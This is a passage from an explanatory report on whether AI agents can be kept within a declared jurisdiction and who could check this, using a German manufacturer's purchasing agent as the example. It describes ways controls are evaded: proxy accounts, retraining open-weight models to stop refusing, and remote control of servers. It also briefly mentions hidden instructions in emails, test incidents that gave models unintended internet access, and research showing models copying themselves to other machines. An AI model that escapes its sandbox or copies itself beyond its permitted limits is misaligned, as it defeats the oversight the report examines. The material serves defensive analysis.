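The sanctions discouraged ordinary users, who had the most to lose and the least technical skill. They had much less effect on a state hacking group, which could call the contracts directly and was already on the SDN list. Pressure on companies is therefore an effective way to reduce overall use but a poor way to stop a determined opponent.

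### Which agents resemble the contract?

Most current agents resemble an exchange's customer in that they depend on companies that can refuse to serve them. The German manufacturer's purchasing agent, for example, needs an American model provider, a data centre in Frankfurt and a bank. The bank could refuse a payment to a sanctioned supplier based on the supplier's name alone.

An agent built on an open-weight model that runs on its owner's hardware and pays in ether is closer to the Tornado Cash contract, because it has no model provider or bank. But someone owns the computer and can change the software or switch it off, so the argument that succeeded for the unchangeable pools would be hard to make for such an agent. If the agent held stablecoins, the issuer could also freeze them.

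However, pressure on companies might reduce the use of such agents much less than it reduced the use of Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash hid each user's transactions among those of other users, so it became less useful whenever somebody left. An agent that buys sensors works just as well with one user as with many.

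## Can today's AI platforms keep an agent inside its declared domain?

AI platforms can keep an honest operator's agent within a broad region, such as the United States or Europe, and can limit the tools and counterparties it uses. They offer much less protection against an operator that wants to break its declaration, because the operator chooses most of the settings. No single product controls every part of an agent, so an operator has to combine controls on the model, the network, the tools and the credentials.

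### Where the model runs

A region setting limits where a provider may process a customer's requests. Anthropic's *Data residency* and OpenAI's API documentation list each company's region options as of late November 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes the options for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Ansari recorded Google's options in May.

| Service | Choices for model processing | Important limit |
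|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | United States or worldwide | Anthropic stores data only in the United States |
| OpenAI's API | United States, Europe, United Arab Emirates or worldwide | Seven other regions cover storage only |
| Amazon Bedrock | One region, one geography (such as the EU) or worldwide | The two wider options can use regions the customer never enabled |
| Google Vertex AI | One region, several regions or worldwide | Logs of requests to other companies' models require the one-region option |

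Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a setting of its own that can keep the German manufacturer's model in Germany. OpenAI's European region covers the whole European Economic Area and Switzerland. The manufacturer could instead use a cloud company's regional endpoint, which keeps both storage and processing in a chosen region, according to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*. Amazon has a group of data centres around Frankfurt, so the manufacturer could run its model there if Amazon offers that model without sending requests elsewhere.

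That condition can be hard to meet. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a customer that wanted its engineers to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with all model processing in London. The technical team first tried Anthropic's newest endpoint on Bedrock, ran into a limitation, and went back to an older interface.

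Region settings can also raise the price. Anthropic charges 10 per cent more to keep requests to its newer models in the United States. OpenAI adds 10 per cent for eligible models released since 5 March 2026, and AWS says worldwide routing saves about 10 per cent. If the manufacturer spent €2,000 a month on its model, a 10 per cent surcharge would add about €200 a month, and staff time would be extra.

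Customers can easily mistake a storage region for a processing region. If a company chooses Singapore for an OpenAI API project, OpenAI stores the content there but may process it in another country. The same is true of ChatGPT Business, according to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, and OpenAI keeps safety and abuse-monitoring data in the United States whichever region the customer picks.

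A guarantee about where data is processed may cover only part of the processing. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* guarantees eligible business customers in Europe that the model will run on GPUs there. Other processors, possibly outside Europe, may extract the text from an uploaded PDF. If an employee uploaded a supplier's price list, its contents could therefore leave Europe before reaching the model. OpenAI has offered the GPU guarantee only since January 2026, according to *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025).

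The API has a similar gap. OpenAI's regional promise doesn't cover "system data", which includes the template a developer writes to set the format of a model's answers. A developer who puts the names of approved suppliers in that template could send those names outside the region without noticing.

After a request has run, an operator can check its region only in the provider's own records. Anthropic reports where the model ran in its reply to each request, and AWS logs the region that processed each request. Operators can use these records to catch an honest mistake, but not a false statement by the provider. Ansari points out that regional records show where a provider routed a request, not which chip processed it, so a stronger guarantee would need hardware proof of location.

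### Destinations, tools and credentials

A region setting for the model doesn't control where the rest of the agent connects. To control that, the operator needs a gateway that blocks every destination not on an approved list. In the experiment where an agent's software silently switched to a cloud provider after its local model failed, such a gateway would have kept the sensor readings on the local network.

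The list contains web addresses, not countries. A supplier with a German web address may run its ordering system in Ireland, or move it there next year without telling its customers.

Traffic from some tools never passes through the operator's gateway. Ansari reports that OpenAI runs its hosted tools on its own machines and that an agent can also reach another company's tool server through OpenAI. A gateway in Frankfurt would detect only the connection to OpenAI, so the manufacturer would have to switch off such tools or restrict them in OpenAI's settings. Anthropic's customers face a related problem. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* says the US-only setting doesn't change where connected services such as Slack or Google Drive process data.

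Tool permissions limit what an agent can do at a permitted destination. All four providers that Ansari examined let developers define each tool's inputs in a fixed format, and the platform can reject a request that doesn't match. The manufacturer could require an order to name one of its 40 approved suppliers and an amount of no more than €10,000. This checks the form of the order, but not whether the order is sensible or whether the supplier is really at its listed location.

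A sandbox, which isolates a tool from the rest of the operator's systems, can limit the damage if the agent runs code or edits files. OpenAI supplies one. The other three providers mostly leave customers to build their own, according to Ansari, so two companies using similar agents may have very different protection.

Limits on an agent's credentials can still apply even if someone copies the agent to another country. Suppose the manufacturer's bank issued a payment key that worked only for the 40 suppliers and up to a monthly total. A copy running abroad could not use the key to pay anyone else, because the bank would enforce the limits itself.

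### Rules that fail silently

An operator can buy the right controls and still set them up wrongly. In September 2026, GitHub, which sells a coding agent, published a notice about misconfigured policy files that fail silently. A policy file lists what an agent may do. If a typo makes a rule unreadable, the program may skip it, and the operator will wrongly believe the restriction is in force.

Some settings can be mistaken for restrictions. In Anthropic's API, an administrator can set the United States as the default location, but any request can override the default and ask for worldwide processing. To prevent this, the administrator must also set a list of allowed locations, so that the API returns an error if a request asks for anywhere else. An agent's developer could test the default, see "us" in every reply, and never notice that the list was missing.

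Permissions can also grow without the customer changing them. Amazon's worldwide routing for a model can expand to more places as AWS opens new regions, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*. An operator that reviewed every country on the routing list in March might have an outdated list by December.

A system is safer if it stops when its rules conflict. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* describes a US routing option that spreads requests for one Claude model over three American regions. If the customer's account policy allows only one of them, requests fail whenever AWS tries to send them to the other two. The customer will soon notice the failure, but to fix it while keeping that routing option, the customer must allow all three regions, which makes the boundary wider than it wanted.

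Operators can catch many of these errors by testing the restrictions after every change. They could ask the agent to contact a forbidden address or request a forbidden region, and confirm that something outside the model blocks the attempt. A test that only checks whether permitted orders still work would miss a rule that had stopped working.

### The Sovereign Assurance Boundary

Tool permissions usually check each request separately against fixed limits. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, He and Yu (2026) propose a fuller check that also uses current evidence and prevents the agent from executing actions itself. They designed it for agents that manage computer systems, and their main example is an agent trying to open a firewall port during an outage. By "sovereign" they mean that the institution keeps control of its own rules, keys and records.

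Applied to the manufacturer's sensor order, the design would work as follows.

1. The agent proposes the order. It has no payment credential and cannot place the order itself.
2. A compiler turns the proposal into a "contract" with fixed fields for the supplier, the amount, the delivery and the way to cancel.
3. A collector attaches evidence, such as the supplier's registration and the current sanctions list, and computes a digital fingerprint of it. Later approvals apply only to that contract and that evidence.
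4. A scorer estimates how much harm the action could do.
5. The score, the manufacturer's policy and any legal restrictions determine the checks. A low-risk order needs only an automatic policy check. A riskier one goes to several independent validators, which vote, and the riskiest orders also need signatures from employees. Some actions are always forbidden.
6. If the order passes, a component called the airlock signs a certificate that is valid for this order only and for a limited time.
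7. A separate execution program, the only part with the payment credential, checks the certificate. It also checks that nobody has revoked it and that neither the policy nor the relevant facts have changed. It then places the order and records the result.

The score in step 4 is a weighted sum,

*R* = α*B* + β*P* + γ*D* + δ*I* + η*U*,

where *B* is the number of systems and services the action affects, *P* the extra privileges it needs, *D* the sensitivity of the data, *I* the difficulty of undoing it and *U* the uncertainty of the evidence. Security engineers choose the weights by replaying past incidents. A sum like this could give a low total to a small, reversible order from a forbidden country. He and Yu therefore don't allow a low score to override a requirement that comes from jurisdiction.

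In one case study, a foreign model proposes restarting some services and exporting diagnostic data. The local system splits this plan into separate contracts and rejects any that would send protected data abroad. It can approve the restart, and the foreign model never receives a credential.

This design would stop a forbidden order but not every disclosure, because it checks actions that change something, and the purchasing agent's harness sends prices and staff names to the American model before the agent proposes any action. In the case study, He and Yu say that sensitive context stays on local machines, but the manufacturer would need another control, such as a filter on outgoing text, to ensure this.

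### What evidence does the design have?

He and Yu built a prototype and gave it each of 500 contracts five times, for 2,500 attempts. Three engineers had labelled each contract with the decision they expected. The work covered cloud systems, software releases and data handling, but not purchasing. Everything ran on one workstation, and the prototype acted on simulated cloud services.

| Measurement | Result |
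|---|---|
| Typical time for a simple policy check | 1.84 milliseconds |
| Typical time with three validators | 185 milliseconds |
| Agreement with the engineers on which checks to apply | 96.8% |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with sending everything to a person | 68.2% |
| Unsafe actions approved | 0.4% |

The delays would hardly matter for a purchasing agent, but the error rate might. If 0.4 per cent refers to all 2,500 attempts, the prototype approved ten unsafe actions, and these could be the same two contracts in each of the five runs. He and Yu describe the weaknesses of simpler controls, such as fixed permissions and audit logs, but report no tests of them on the same 500 contracts. The results therefore show that the check is fast enough to use, but not that it is safer than a well-kept supplier list.

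He and Yu also sketch a proof that the agent cannot act without a certificate. The proof assumes that every system accepts changes only from the execution program. A forgotten password that the agent could find would break that assumption. For location rules, they name incomplete or inaccurate equipment labels as a remaining risk, since a server in Ireland labeled as German would pass a check for German servers.

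The design does not restrain the manufacturer either. Whoever runs the airlock writes the policy and holds the signing key, so a dishonest operator could approve anything and produce valid certificates for it.

### Ansari's ratings

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, compares how well such controls hold against different opponents. Fifteen of its twenty mechanisms already have commercial technology in production, including "jurisdiction-bounded inference", which includes the region settings described above. Ansari rates this mechanism separately against deployers (who correspond to operators) and against users.

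| Opponent's capability | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Adequate | Adequate |
| Medium | Partial | Partial |
| High, such as a state | Inadequate | Inadequate |

In the deployer's case, the bottom row reflects a state's ability to run models on its own machines, where no provider's region setting applies. Against such a deployer, Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate. The other three offer partial protection: attestation from protected hardware, cryptographic signatures on tool calls, and limits on how many requests a customer can send. Ordinary users are easier to contain, and 13 mechanisms are adequate against those with low capability.

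Ansari read the documentation of four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS) as it stood on 22 May 2026, and chose the more cautious rating when in doubt. "In production" means only that a company sells the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it.

The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Nobody repeated the 240 ratings against opponents, which include those in the table above. Ansari also searched the providers' documents, including an AWS guide of about 4,800 pages, by keyword instead of reading them in full. Some ratings look inconsistent. Hardware attestation is rated adequate against a deployer of medium capability but only partial against one of low capability, who should be easier to stop.

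These weaknesses affect the middle of the scale more than the ends. No second rater is needed to establish that an operator that owns its machines can ignore a provider's settings. It is much less certain whether the settings hold "partially" against a moderately capable company, because Ansari did not test any of them in an attack.

### Regional sales bans and proxy accounts

AI companies also refuse to serve customers in some countries. This boundary applies to the customer rather than the computation, and the company enforces it against people who may be trying to deceive it. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries, including China, in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, because such firms had been using subsidiaries elsewhere to get access.

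Companies have used proxy accounts to get around these bans. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and collect its answers to train their own models. Some of the access came through commercial resellers, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another could replace it.

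The figures are Anthropic's own and include only the accounts it found. They average about 670 exchanges per account, which is unremarkable for one business customer. Anthropic said it linked the accounts through IP addresses, details of the requests and other shared features. This works against a large operation because thousands of accounts tend to resemble each other in some way.

A single purchasing agent run by a company in a banned country would be much harder to spot, because it would need only one account and would send ordinary business requests. The company would need a reseller or foreign partner willing to take the risk, but no special skills. It would have to pay the reseller's fee, let the intermediary see its data, and accept that it might lose service without warning. For a company that handles trade secrets, exposing its data may be the greatest deterrent.

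As with chips rented abroad, the provider can't use a region setting to identify who is behind an account. A customer in a banned country could use a proxy account and choose European processing, and every record would correctly show that the model ran in Europe.

### Passing work to other agents

The manufacturer can control what its agent sends to the purchasing broker's agent, but not what happens to that information afterwards. It could send only the type and number of sensors and withhold staff names, the maximum price and the payment credential. This would limit what the broker could disclose if its own agent ran in an unsuitable country or hired another agent.

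No major platform sells a control that follows a task from one company's agent to the next. Ansari considered "intent-verified delegation chains", which would check that each agent was still carrying out the original instruction. Ansari left them off the list of twenty, having found at most one academic source for them and no product from the four providers.

He and Yu's design would not fill this gap either, because its execution program controls only systems that the manufacturer owns or has a credential for. The purchasing broker could run a similar system and return a signed certificate, but the manufacturer would then depend on the broker's policy and equipment labels.

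Another company can stand between the harness and the model, as OpenRouter does when it passes customers' requests to many model providers. OpenRouter's *In-Region Routing* warns that when a customer uses a global endpoint, a model from an American or European lab may run anywhere the company serving the request operates. OpenRouter sells business customers a rule that rejects requests sent to the wrong regional address. The rule could prevent accidents, but the manufacturer would rely on two companies' statements about location instead of one.

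### Models that no provider can cut off

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware avoids every control that depends on a model provider. Small models run on an ordinary laptop, while the largest need a server with several data-centre GPUs. The cost of that hardware keeps some people from running the most capable models, but they can still run one good enough to compare prices and fill in order forms. Ansari expects this gap in control to widen as open-weight models approach the capability of the best commercial ones.

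The operator can also retrain such a model, which can remove any tendency to refuse forbidden tasks. Retraining doesn't affect controls that other parties run outside the model. A bank can still reject a payment, and a supplier can still ask for a company registration number. Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, an agent on private hardware has an owner, but the authorities would have to find that person or company first.

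An honest manufacturer that installed such a model in Frankfurt could block the machine from connecting to any outside model. It would then know where the model ran without relying on an American provider's statement. It might have to accept a less capable model, and it would be responsible for security updates and for monitoring the agent's actions.

### Which failures can the controls stop?

The controls work best when the person who sets them up is not the person who causes the failure.

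| Source of failure | Most useful control | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A gateway that blocks every unlisted destination | A hosted tool may connect from the provider's network |
| Dishonest employee | A supplier list and a monthly spending limit that the employee can't change | An approved supplier may be in league with the employee |
| Hidden instructions in an email or web page | Tool permissions and a check before each action | The agent may misuse a tool it is allowed to use |
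| The agent's own conduct | A sandbox, with credentials kept outside it | The operator may have left a password or connection within reach |
| Dishonest operator | Refusal by a provider, bank or supplier | The operator may use a proxy account or an open-weight model |

A monthly limit would stop an employee from splitting up a large purchase to get around the €10,000 cap on each order. If the agent followed hidden instructions, the supplier list could prevent it from paying a criminal's account. The list could not prevent it from ordering 100,000 unneeded sensors from an approved supplier, so the quantity needs a limit as well.

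Most of the evidence on agents' own conduct comes from cases where the controls were missing. In three of the 2026 incidents, a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models internet access that a gateway outside the test environment might have blocked. Researchers have also found that some models can copy themselves to another machine when given the necessary access in an experiment.

### The purchasing agent's four locations

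The manufacturer could hold some parts of its agent to "Germany only" and would have to change its declaration for others.

| Location | How far the manufacturer can hold it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model computes | In Germany, with a suitable cloud region or its own open-weight model | Accidents, employees and the agent, but not the manufacturer |
| Where the tools and data sit | Tools in Frankfurt, but data only if it controls what each request contains | Mainly accidents and careless employees |
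| Where the actions take effect | With listed suppliers, through limits enforced by the bank | Employees and the agent, and the manufacturer too if the bank sets the rules |
| Where the law can reach the responsible person | Only by choosing companies that German courts can reach | No technical control settles this |

The third location is the easiest to restrict, because the bank can refuse a payment wherever the agent runs. To order from Singapore, the manufacturer would have to replace its claim that it buys only in Germany with a published list of the countries it buys from.

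The second is the hardest to check in daily use. A gateway can block a forbidden address, but the agent must send some information to every supplier it deals with. The manufacturer could withhold personnel files with little disruption, since an agent doesn't need them to buy sensors.

The purchasing broker remains the main difficulty. The manufacturer can't set the region for the broker's model, inspect its gateway or limit whom the broker hires. It could require these controls in a contract and sue if the broker broke it. Or it could let its own agent order directly from the supplier in Singapore. That would make more work for its staff, but the order would pass through one fewer machine whose country the manufacturer doesn't know.

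## Who could check that an agent stays where it is declared to be?

No single party can check everything in an agent's declaration. A cloud company knows where its machines are, a bank knows whom the agent pays, and often only the operator knows how the parts fit together. A reliable check would have to combine their evidence, and someone other than the operator would have to judge it. No country is known to run such a system for agents. The nearest working model is US online gambling, where regulators make companies check each player's location and can fine those that don't.

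### Evidence, judgement and action

Checking requires someone to produce evidence, someone to decide whether it supports the declaration, and someone to act on that decision. For the German manufacturer's purchasing agent, the data centre in Frankfurt could sign a statement about its machines, an independent verifier could compare the statement with the declaration, and the manufacturer's bank could refuse payments if the two didn't match.

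If the manufacturer did all three jobs itself, the check would add little to its own assurance. But independence doesn't help when the evidence is false, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly were. The verifier's decision also has no effect unless it reaches someone who can stop the agent, such as the bank or the model provider.

Seven kinds of organisation could do some of this checking. Nobody has compared them on real agents, so the entries below are inferences from how agents are built and from the older cases.

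| Candidate | What it can see | Reason to look away | Reach across borders | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own settings, logs and contracts | It pays for any breach it reports | Its own systems only | Low |
| Cloud host | Where its machines are and which account uses them | The operator is its customer | All its data centres | Low |
| Hardware maker | Which chips reply, and roughly from where | Strict checks may cost it sales | Wherever its chips are online | Millions of dollars a year, spread over all its chips |
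| Counterparty | The agent's requests and payments to it | Refusing means losing a sale | Any agent that wants to deal with it | Low if agents carry standard credentials |
| Accredited auditor | Whatever it has a right to inspect | The operator may choose and pay it | Wherever it may enter | High for each visit |
| National regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | It may favour national companies | Its own territory and firms that need its licence | Public money and specialist staff |
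| International body | Whatever its members agree to show | It depends on its members' support | Member states only | High, after long negotiations |

The operator can best see where an agent is running but has the least incentive to report that it has left its declared location. TikTok itself issued the correction about data stored in China, but another firm might have kept quiet.

Hosts and hardware makers can locate machines cheaply, but a machine's location doesn't show whose agent is running on it, because one chip can answer requests from many customers at once. A regulator can compel people to produce evidence, while private checkers can do so only by contract. But the regulator needs staff to read that evidence, and the US export agency is already short of money for checking chips. Gambling regulators handle the workload by making licensed companies do most of the checking.

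### How gambling regulators check location

Each US state decides whether to allow online gambling, so a company can usually take bets only from players inside the state that licensed it. The New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's *Internet and Mobile Gaming* requires a casino's system to detect a player's location at login and then as often as the company's approved plan specifies. If the player is outside the permitted area, the system must refuse bets until the player returns to it. For one category of play, the boundary is the casino hotel's property, including the swimming pool but not the parking garage.

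New Jersey also restricts the company's side of the transaction. The main gaming equipment must be in a state-approved secure area in Atlantic City. Employees who need confidential account information for jobs such as fraud prevention must be physically in New Jersey. Players must accept that New Jersey will resolve any disputes. The state therefore controls where the software runs, where the customer is and whose law applies, which is most of what "Germany only" might mean.

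There are exceptions for players elsewhere if the laws involved allow it or New Jersey has a reciprocal agreement with the other jurisdiction. Players must also agree not to use bots, so a betting agent would break the rules even if it ran in Atlantic City.

The checking technology needs approval as well. GeoComply, which sells location checks, announced in November 2013 that its system had passed laboratory tests and won the New Jersey regulator's approval after months of evaluation (GeoComply (2013)). In Massachusetts, an independent laboratory must certify betting equipment before a company can use it. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* gives the laboratory access to source code, which it can compile to confirm that the result is identical to the submitted software. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Sports Wagering Equipment* adopts, with amendments,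 a technical standard from Gaming Laboratories International, a private testing company.

Under a Maryland proposal, the State Lottery and Gaming Control Agency's *Geolocation Systems* (2025), an approved laboratory would test each licensee's geolocation system before launch and every year afterwards. Testers would try to place bets from several distances on both sides of the state line, and while crossing it. They would use fixed and mobile connections and confirm that the system checks location again as soon as the IP address changes. The regulator would get read-only access to the system.

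The proposal would also require companies to detect remote desktop software, which lets someone in California control a computer in Maryland. An operator abroad could similarly control an agent on a Frankfurt server.

### How often do the gambling checks fail?

Published accuracy figures come from the technology's seller and mostly measure wrong refusals. When New Jersey launched online gambling in late 2013, GeoComply located users by nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone towers, among other signals. Its chief executive, Anna Sainsbury, said that about one in ten users was wrongly told they were outside the state, according to GeoComply's *Internet gambling off to good start in New Jersey*. She later put the success rate at 95 per cent in an interview published by GeoComply, but neither figure shows how many people outside the state were wrongly accepted.

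In 2018, a gambler in Nevada edited the code in his browser so that a New Jersey casino site would place him in New Jersey. He lost $29, and New Jersey fined Gaming Innovation Group, which ran the site's technology, $25,000, the Associated Press (2019) reported. The site had relied on data that the player could change. Accepting a server's location from a file that its owner wrote has the same weakness.

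Promised repairs don't always work either. In 2016, the Nevada betting company CG Technology reported that it had taken a bet from Maryland and said it would update its location software. Regulators accused it of taking seven more out-of-state bets, from California, Texas and Arizona, over two days in April 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada Gaming Commission could fine CG Technologies $250K*. KSL's *Nevada regulators approve deal with sports books operator* reports that the company settled the case, which also covered wrong payouts and other errors.

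The most detailed recent numbers come from Massachusetts, where a staff memo alleged that BetMGM accepted four groups of forbidden bets on 23 October 2025 (Mullan, 2026, *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses*).

| Why BetMGM should have refused | Accounts | Bets | Total stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player was in another state where BetMGM has a licence | 9 | 17 | $392 |
| Player was somewhere BetMGM has no licence | 56 | 109 | $4,936.59 |
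| Player was in Massachusetts but too close to the border | 3 | 3 | $66 |
| Player was in Massachusetts but the device had been modified or had a software problem | 25 | 190 | $15,565.42 |

These are allegations, and without the total number of bets that day they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. More than half of the 319 bets came from people who were in the right state but were using devices that BetMGM should not have trusted. Massachusetts expects a company to refuse a bet when the evidence is unreliable, even if the reported location is correct. The same rule for agents would require a bank to reject a German location reading from a machine with unapproved software. The process is slow, though. The commission discussed the case on 5 November 2026, more than a year after the bets.

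Another Massachusetts case involved no technical failure. Bill Simmons, a media personality, said on his podcast in August 2026 that an acquaintance in Massachusetts had placed bets for him through his FanDuel account. FanDuel told the commission there were 22 bets, worth $21,800. Tupikova (2026), in *FanDuel Voided Bill Simmons's Bets After He Admitted Proxy Betting*, reports that the acquaintance was his daughter's boyfriend and had Simmons's login. A location check would have correctly found the boyfriend in Massachusetts. A company outside Germany could similarly ask a German firm to run an agent for it, and might not disclose the arrangement.

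### App stores as checkers

Apple and Google add a private check before a gambling app reaches a phone. Successive versions of Apple's App Review Guidelines have tied gambling apps to licensed places. The version published on 16 October 2026 requires such an app to have permission for the locations where people use it and to block use everywhere else, according to *How Geolocation Tech Decides Where You Can Gamble Online* (2026) on GISuser, a mapping technology site that takes sponsored posts. The same article reports that Google's application form lists 45 countries and requires a valid licence for each country or US state where the developer distributes the app.

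An Apple customer's account setting determines which national store they can buy from, but someone with a Japanese account may be in France, so a gambling app also has to check the phone's location. An agent's declaration is like the account setting, and a platform that lists agents could require a separate location check before letting them run.

Offshore casinos avoid both app stores by running in a web browser. They may check a visitor's location by looking up the IP address. MaxMind, a database company, estimates that it matches an IP address to the right country 99.8 per cent of the time but to the right US state only about 80 per cent, according to GISuser. Like these casinos, an agent built on an open-weight model could avoid a platform's rules by never applying to the platform.

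Gambling companies obey mainly because they need a licence to do business. A manufacturer needs no licence to run a purchasing agent, so a regulator would have to create one or work through companies it already licenses, such as banks. Phones are also easier to locate than rented servers, because they carry satellite receivers and detect nearby Wi-Fi networks.

GeoComply now wants governments to check the locations of AI chips too. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), which it wrote with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, promotes measuring reply delays and calls this method "uniquely resilient" to false locations. That is too strong for systems that estimate distance from ordinary internet delays, because private fibre can defeat them. To expose a compromised landmark server, GeoComply suggests that the servers time each other, which should help as long as most of them have not been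 compromised.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Private auditors could visit more sites than a small agency can. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS, the US export agency, accredit independent firms to examine shipping records, inspect data centres and review exporters' customer checks. No accreditation system exists yet. An auditor would review a site's documents before a visit, compare a random sample of chips with the inventory, photograph the sampled chips, and send BIS a report with any discrepancies and proposed corrections. BIS might also have to share confidential export filings with the auditor.

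Auditors need a reliable list of what they should find. BIS's records show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many are at a particular site today. BIS requires up-to-date inventories only from data centres in a special approval programme, which also report twice a year. Before auditing the purchasing agent, an auditor would need a list of its models, hosts, tools and credentials, and the same list for the broker if the contract allowed it.

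The main weakness is that the client pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a breach may lose the client to a more forgiving competitor. New Jersey lets a casino choose the professional who does its annual security assessment, but the regulator must approve the choice and receives the full report, including the casino's response. The regulator can therefore reject a bad auditor, but the auditor still wants the casino to hire it again.

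Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured how much this matters in an experiment published in 2013. They studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because several rules changed together, the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

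A regulator could copy these rules for agents by charging operators a fee, assigning auditors itself and rechecking a sample of their work. An agent's past conduct is harder to measure a second time than pollution, so operators would have to keep logs they could not alter. Auditors could also borrow Maryland's method and try to make the agent cross its boundary, for instance by asking it to use a host in a forbidden country. Even a good audit would describe the agent only on the day of the visit, because the operator can change its settings afterwards.

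### What a signed agent proves

A counterparty deals with the agent while it is acting, so it can refuse before any harm occurs, but it first has to recognise the agent. Web Bot Auth, a method that an IETF working group began developing in 2025, uses digital signatures for this.

1. The agent's operator, or the company that supplies the agent, publishes a public key on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching secret key. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and includes a creation time and an expiry time.
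3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The site decides whether to serve the agent, using its own list of companies it trusts.

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key made the request. The original drafts have no required field for the machine's location, the operator's country or the law that governs the agent. The web address where the key appears is poor evidence of any of these.

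Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, also uses signatures of this kind and distinguishes an agent browsing from one ready to pay. It can also carry information about the shopper, including a country and postcode, which would help a shop apply its own country's consumer rules. But this is the shopper's location, and the agent may be running elsewhere.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, records what the customer has authorised in a signed "mandate". In its first version, a mandate for a purchase the customer won't supervise can list the permitted sellers and an expiry date. The manufacturer could use such a mandate to limit its agent to 40 approved suppliers, and a supplier could check that it was on the list. The protocol can carry a domain restriction but not proof of where the agent runs.

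Developers could add the missing information in two ways. The simpler way is to include a signed statement from a registry, like the one in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, that names the responsible company's country. The other is to release the signing key only to a machine that has proved its location, as the draft by Krishnan and colleagues would do for sensitive credentials. A shop could then treat a valid signature as indirect evidence of location, as long as the key stayed on that machine.

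Neither addition would expose an agent that doesn't sign its requests and passes for a person using a browser. Signatures help honest agents get in, but a shop would still have to detect unsigned agents and turn them away, at the risk of turning away human customers too. Few shops will do that unless they face a penalty for serving the wrong agent, as American companies do under sanctions law.

### Could rival states check each other's agents?

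Research on international AI agreements has concentrated on much larger targets than a single agent. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how states could check activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, even when another state tries to hide a violation. They divide the problem into checking that declared computing is what its owner claims and checking that no computing is undeclared. They propose six methods, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews.

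Their paper leaves smaller activities out deliberately, to avoid intruding on them. The last column below is therefore an inference about the purchasing agent.

| Method | How it would check a large cluster | Would it find one small agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Only on a participating chip, and only if inspectors know what to look for |
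| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Rarely, since a small model may fit on one chip |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare total activity with the declared total | No |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Yes, if someone who knows about it comes forward |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Yes, if they question the right person |
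| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted communications | Possibly, if the agent seems worth the effort |

Power meters fail to detect an agent because it uses so little of a data centre's computing capacity. A data centre with 5,000 chips has 3.6 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. An agent that kept one chip busy the whole time would use 720 of them, or 0.02 per cent. Inspectors would have to account for all other use almost perfectly to notice it.

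The methods that depend on people need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available. They also point out that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A hidden training project might need hundreds of staff, any of whom could talk, but one person can run a purchasing agent alone.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a control in which inspectors would sharply limit the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The limit is designed to let the group keep producing text but prevent it from joining other groups to train a large model. An agent mostly exchanges text with its model, so it would work normally under this limit.

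They also consider monitoring every running copy of a model, which is closer to what a check on agents would need. They call this difficult because inspectors would have to know about all the copies. One approach they consider promising is to secure a model so well that it never leaves its data centre, and then watch that data centre closely. This might work for a company's private model, but it can't work for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

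Scher and Thiergart also suggest building models that refuse to violate international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. But an operator could retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so a rival state would still have to check which model the agent used.

For small agents, states might do better to recognise each other's checks than to search each other's territory. New Jersey's reciprocal agreements are a modest example. They let a player in one place gamble under a licence issued in another. But such agreements require regulators to trust each other, and verification is least necessary between states that already do.

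### What location checks reveal

Frequent location checks can reveal far more than whether an agent has left its permitted area. If the agent runs on its owner's phone, a year of readings would show where that person lives, works and travels. If it runs in a data centre, a competitor could learn from the readings which sites a company uses and when it moves work between them, and an attacker could use them to choose a target. New Jersey requires players to let the operator and the regulator monitor and record their location. Massachusetts has restricted betting companies' use of sensitive account information since September 2023, according to Hunton's *Massachusetts Sports Wagering and Data Privacy Regulations Take Effect*.

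Much of this exposure is unnecessary, because a bank that requires an agent to run in Germany doesn't need to know that it runs in Frankfurt. If the bank accepted a zero-knowledge proof that the agent's machine was in Germany, it would have no detailed location history to lose, sell or hand over to the police.

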